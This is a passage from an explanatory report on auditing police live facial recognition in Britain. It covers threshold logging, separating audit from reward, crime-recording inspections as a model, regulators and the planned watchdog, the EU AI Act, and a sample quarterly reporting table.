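Without a log, monthly figures can hide the effect of a change made partway through the month. Say a police force makes 60 stops and 30 arrests in March. In the first 20 days of April it makes 40 stops and 20 arrests. Someone then lowers the threshold, and the force makes 60 stops and 12 arrests in the last ten days. The monthly total rises from 30 arrests to 32. With the log, a reader can compare April before and after the change and see that the hit rate fell from 50% to 20%. At the old setting, the force would have made about 20 stops and ten arrests in the last ten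 days, so it made about 40 extra stops for two extra arrests.

The log has to record the software version and other settings as well as the threshold. A new version can give the same face a different score, so a threshold of 55 may be looser or stricter after an update. Essex Police kept theirs at 55 in 2026 while the supplier changed the software and the minimum face size. In *Beyond Responsible AI*, Bland says every evaluation of police AI should report whether the system or its environment changed partway through. He argues that evaluators are never testing the algorithm alone, because the threshold, the officers' training and local policy all affect the result.

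### Reporting several thresholds

The National Physical Laboratory tested the software that British police use to search custody photographs. It measured a true positive rate of 99.8% at a threshold of 0.70 and a false positive rate of zero at a threshold of 0.90. To prevent anyone from presenting two such figures as if they came from the same threshold, a force should publish a table with both rates at each of several thresholds, including the one in use.

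Live results are harder to report this way because officers act only on alerts above the current threshold. But the force can still publish the hit rate among its weakest alerts.

### Separating the record from the reward

In London, the officers who respond to an alert also provide most of the evidence on whether it was correct. A police force could instead have a separate unit decide whether each alert was correct and whether each arrest was for the reason on the watchlist.

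Police in England and Wales already have a similar arrangement for crime records. Every force has a crime registrar, who makes the final decision in an audit on whether a crime should be recorded or cancelled. According to *Force crime registrar*, a page by the police inspectorate HMICFRS, the registrar must be outside operational line command and answer to a designated chief officer. The registrar therefore does not report to a commander who wants fewer burglaries recorded.

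The Office for Statistics Regulation spoke to nine police forces about the reforms that followed the scandal over unrecorded crime. In its *What we found*, one force describes a "sterile corridor" between the staff who record crimes and the staff who monitor performance. Some forces have also moved recording from patrol officers to a central unit, since a few hundred specialists are likely to apply the rules more consistently than thousands of officers with other work to do. But separation isn't enough by itself. London's Metropolitan Police have had a central unit for many years, and inspectors still rated their crime recording only "adequate".

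### Tracing calls to recorded crimes

The other half of the reform was outside inspection. Between 2021 and 2025, inspectors randomly sampled 19,414 reports made by the public to all 43 police forces. They listened to the calls, worked out which crimes officers should have recorded, and checked whether those crimes were in the records.

HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?* gives the estimated share of reported crimes that police recorded.

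| Inspections | All crime | Violent crime | Sexual offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80.5% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| 2016–20 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
| 2021–22 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
| 2023–25 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 95.9% |

The inspectors estimate that police failed to record about 285,000 crimes in the year to March 2025, compared with more than 800,000 in the 2014 inspection. All nine forces told the Office for Statistics Regulation that inspections had been instrumental in improving their records.

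The last row of the table may slightly overstate how well police record crime. In May 2023 the Home Office changed the rules. If a victim reports stalking and criminal damage by the same person, police now usually record only the stalking. A force that recorded only the stalking used to score one out of two and now scores one out of one. The inspectorate believes most of the recent gain is real, but the statistics regulator thinks the figures from before and after the change can't be compared directly. Most of the improvement since 2014 came before the change.

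Crime recording at some forces got worse again. Sussex Police recorded 94.6% of crimes in 2016 but 85.6% in the 2021–22 inspections, and Devon and Cornwall Police fell from 93.4% to 84.0% over a similar period. A good audit is therefore not a reliable guide to the quality of a force's records five years later.

Auditors will also miss problems if they sample only the records most likely to contain them. The inspectors' main sample came from reports that were likely to involve a crime. When they separately checked incidents that officers had closed as antisocial behaviour against an individual, they found that police had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes in them.

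An auditor of facial recognition could start by comparing the software's stored alerts with custody records and officers' body-worn video, if the police force kept the alerts long enough. The auditor needn't check every alert. If 40 of London's 2,077 alerts in a year had been wrongly classified, a random sample of 200 would have had a 98% chance of including at least one. The auditor would still need volunteers to measure how often the software fails to flag people it should.

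### What the current rules allow

The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) advises forces that false alerts should be 0.1% or less in most situations. This limit is very generous because it is a percentage of everyone who walks past. In Victoria in May 2026, when about 21,500 faces were scanned, it would have allowed 21 false alerts alongside the three correct ones. Over the year in which London's cameras scanned three million faces and produced ten false alerts, it would have allowed about 3,000.

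If those 3,000 people had been arrested at the 3.6% rate seen in section 60 searches, the force could have added 108 arrests to its 962 and still met the guideline. Moving the van to a street twice as busy would also double the number of false alerts the guideline allows. A second limit, on the share of alerts that are false, would prevent this.

The College leaves the acceptable level of false alerts to a senior officer in the force, so the force that takes credit for the arrests also makes this decision. But the College advises forces to measure the true positive rate with seeded cases, such as police staff.

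Police forces have different rules on who may lower the threshold. South Wales Police use 0.64 and allow a lower setting only if an application gives "a full rationale", according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The Metropolitan Police have used 0.64 since July 2024; their earlier minimum was 0.6. No judge has to approve a reduction. Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, told the Guardian that police in England and Wales are "really just marking their own homework".

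Courts have given little help with such choices. Ball (2026) reports in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* that when the High Court upheld the London policy in April 2026, it ruled only on whether the policy was lawful and left the policy choices to others.

### Regulators and the planned watchdog

The ICO, the data protection regulator, began auditing police facial recognition in 2025, starting with the South Wales and Gwent forces. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* reports that the ICO agreed the audit's scope with both forces beforehand. The ICO (2025) warned that the results did not amount to approval for other forces.

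By August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* lists areas that needed work, including keeping clear records and checking that systems are accurate. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces complied better when using live facial recognition than when searching stored images.

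These audits are useful, but they cover how police handle personal data. A force could pass one and still count an arrest for an unrelated knife as a success for its cameras. The ICO also depends on what others tell it, and it learned late of the bias in the national database software despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. An auditor needs the power to demand test results and records of setting changes without first knowing that they exist.

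The watchdog the government promised in November 2026 could ask a court to stop a police force from using facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes that this body take over and expand the work now divided among the ICO, the police inspectorate, the Forensic Science Regulator and several others. The Home Office also promises a legal code of practice and independent tests for bias by age, sex and race.

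Tests for bias would not prevent inflated arrest counts, so the code would have to specify who may change a threshold and what police forces must publish. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies in England and Wales. He welcomed the plans but asked who will judge whether a technology works and whether the watchdog will have enough money. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) also mentions differences in practice that he saw between forces at recent deployments.

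The watchdog will need to be independent of the Home Office as well as the police. The Home Office pays for camera vans, cites the Croydon arrests as evidence that they work, and has its own operating procedure for using live facial recognition in enforcement. Its record on checking police data is also mixed. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that the Home Office asked forces to confirm that their crime figures were accurate but did not monitor how they checked them.

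The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, largely prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public, with exceptions for some serious cases. The Act also lets companies test other high-risk systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market, but they must first submit a plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit answer. A test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more, and testers must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

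People must normally consent to take part in a test. Testers of law enforcement systems can skip this step if asking for consent would make the test impossible, but then neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people involved. A silent test could meet this condition, but a trial that counts arrests probably could not. The rules cover testing before a product's release, so they would not stop an organisation from loosening the settings of a system it had already adopted.

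### A short reporting template

A force could publish the following figures every quarter. The numbers are invented, and the two quarters have similar crowds.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and software version | 0.64, version 5 | 0.60, version 5 |
| Share of watchlist wanted for arrest | 65% | 65% |
| Faces scanned | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Alerts | 200 | 600 |
| Alerts without an identity check | 6 | 30 |
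| People stopped and identified | 194 | 570 |
| Of these, the wrong person | 4 | 370 |
| Arrests for the reason on the watchlist | 95 | 100 |
| Other arrests | 5 | 24 |
| Arrests after alerts within 0.04 of the threshold | 12 from 30 stops | 24 from 376 stops |
| Volunteers recognised | 160 of 200 walks | 170 of 200 walks |

A press release could announce that arrests rose by 24%, from 100 to 124. The table shows that 19 of the 24 extra arrests were unrelated to the watchlist, and that officers stopped 366 more people by mistake. The force would still meet the College's 0.1% guideline, even if all 30 unchecked alerts were false.

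The real benefit of the lower threshold is that the software recognised the volunteers on 85% of their walks, up from 80%. The force should run both thresholds on the same footage, because a difference this small between two separate sets of walks could easily be chance.

Other ways of improving the figures would show up elsewhere in the table. If the force had removed people under court conditions from the watchlist, the share wanted for arrest would have risen. If it had stopped checking doubtful matches, more alerts would have been recorded without an identity check.

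A benefits office could adapt the table by replacing stops with penalties, and arrests with frauds confirmed by investigators who did not know which claims the software had flagged. It should also publish the number of penalties overturned on appeal and the number that nobody has reviewed. Neither version of the table shows what would have happened without the system. Estimating that requires a comparison group.

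### Evasion, cost and new targets

Publishing the threshold for street cameras would give criminals little help, though police sometimes argue otherwise. A wanted man who knows that the threshold is 0.64 still can't calculate his own score, which depends on the photograph the police hold, the camera and the software. Police in London publish the threshold for every deployment and continue to make arrests. Results showing how well a cap or scarf defeats the software would be more useful to a wanted man, and a force could reasonably show those only to its auditors.

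The objection is stronger for fraud detection. If a benefits office announces that it ignores differences of less than $500, a claimant can safely hide $499. The office could give the exact threshold to an outside auditor and tell the public only when it had changed and whether it went up or down.

Cost is an obstacle. Several forces told the Office for Statistics Regulation that they had closed their central crime-recording units to save money, though some later brought them back. Checking 200 alerts at half an hour each would take 100 hours, which is modest when the Home Office is spending £11 million to triple the programme's fleet of vans. Tests with volunteers cost more, so a force might run them once a year and after every software update. Bland suggests matching the effort to the risk, so that an assistant that answers staff questions about human resources would need much less evidence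 than facial recognition. He also proposes a shared register of evaluations, including those with disappointing results, so that each force doesn't pay to learn the same thing.

The new measures can become targets too, as happened with crime recording. After a poor grade from the inspectors, one police force began "recording everything", including incidents that later turned out not to be crimes. Inspectors found that 379 of the 16,257 recorded crimes in their sample, or 2.3%, should not have been recorded, and in some forces the figure was up to 5%. They tell forces about these errors but count only missing crimes against the grade, so a force worried about its grade has good reason to record too much.

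A watchdog that penalised only false alerts would similarly encourage forces to set the threshold so high that they missed most wanted people. Rewarding only the share of volunteers recognised would encourage forces to lower it, and the College of Policing already warns forces and suppliers against focusing too much on that share. Grading both measures together makes it harder to improve one by worsening the other. The volunteers should also change from test to test, or a supplier could tune its software to recognise their faces.
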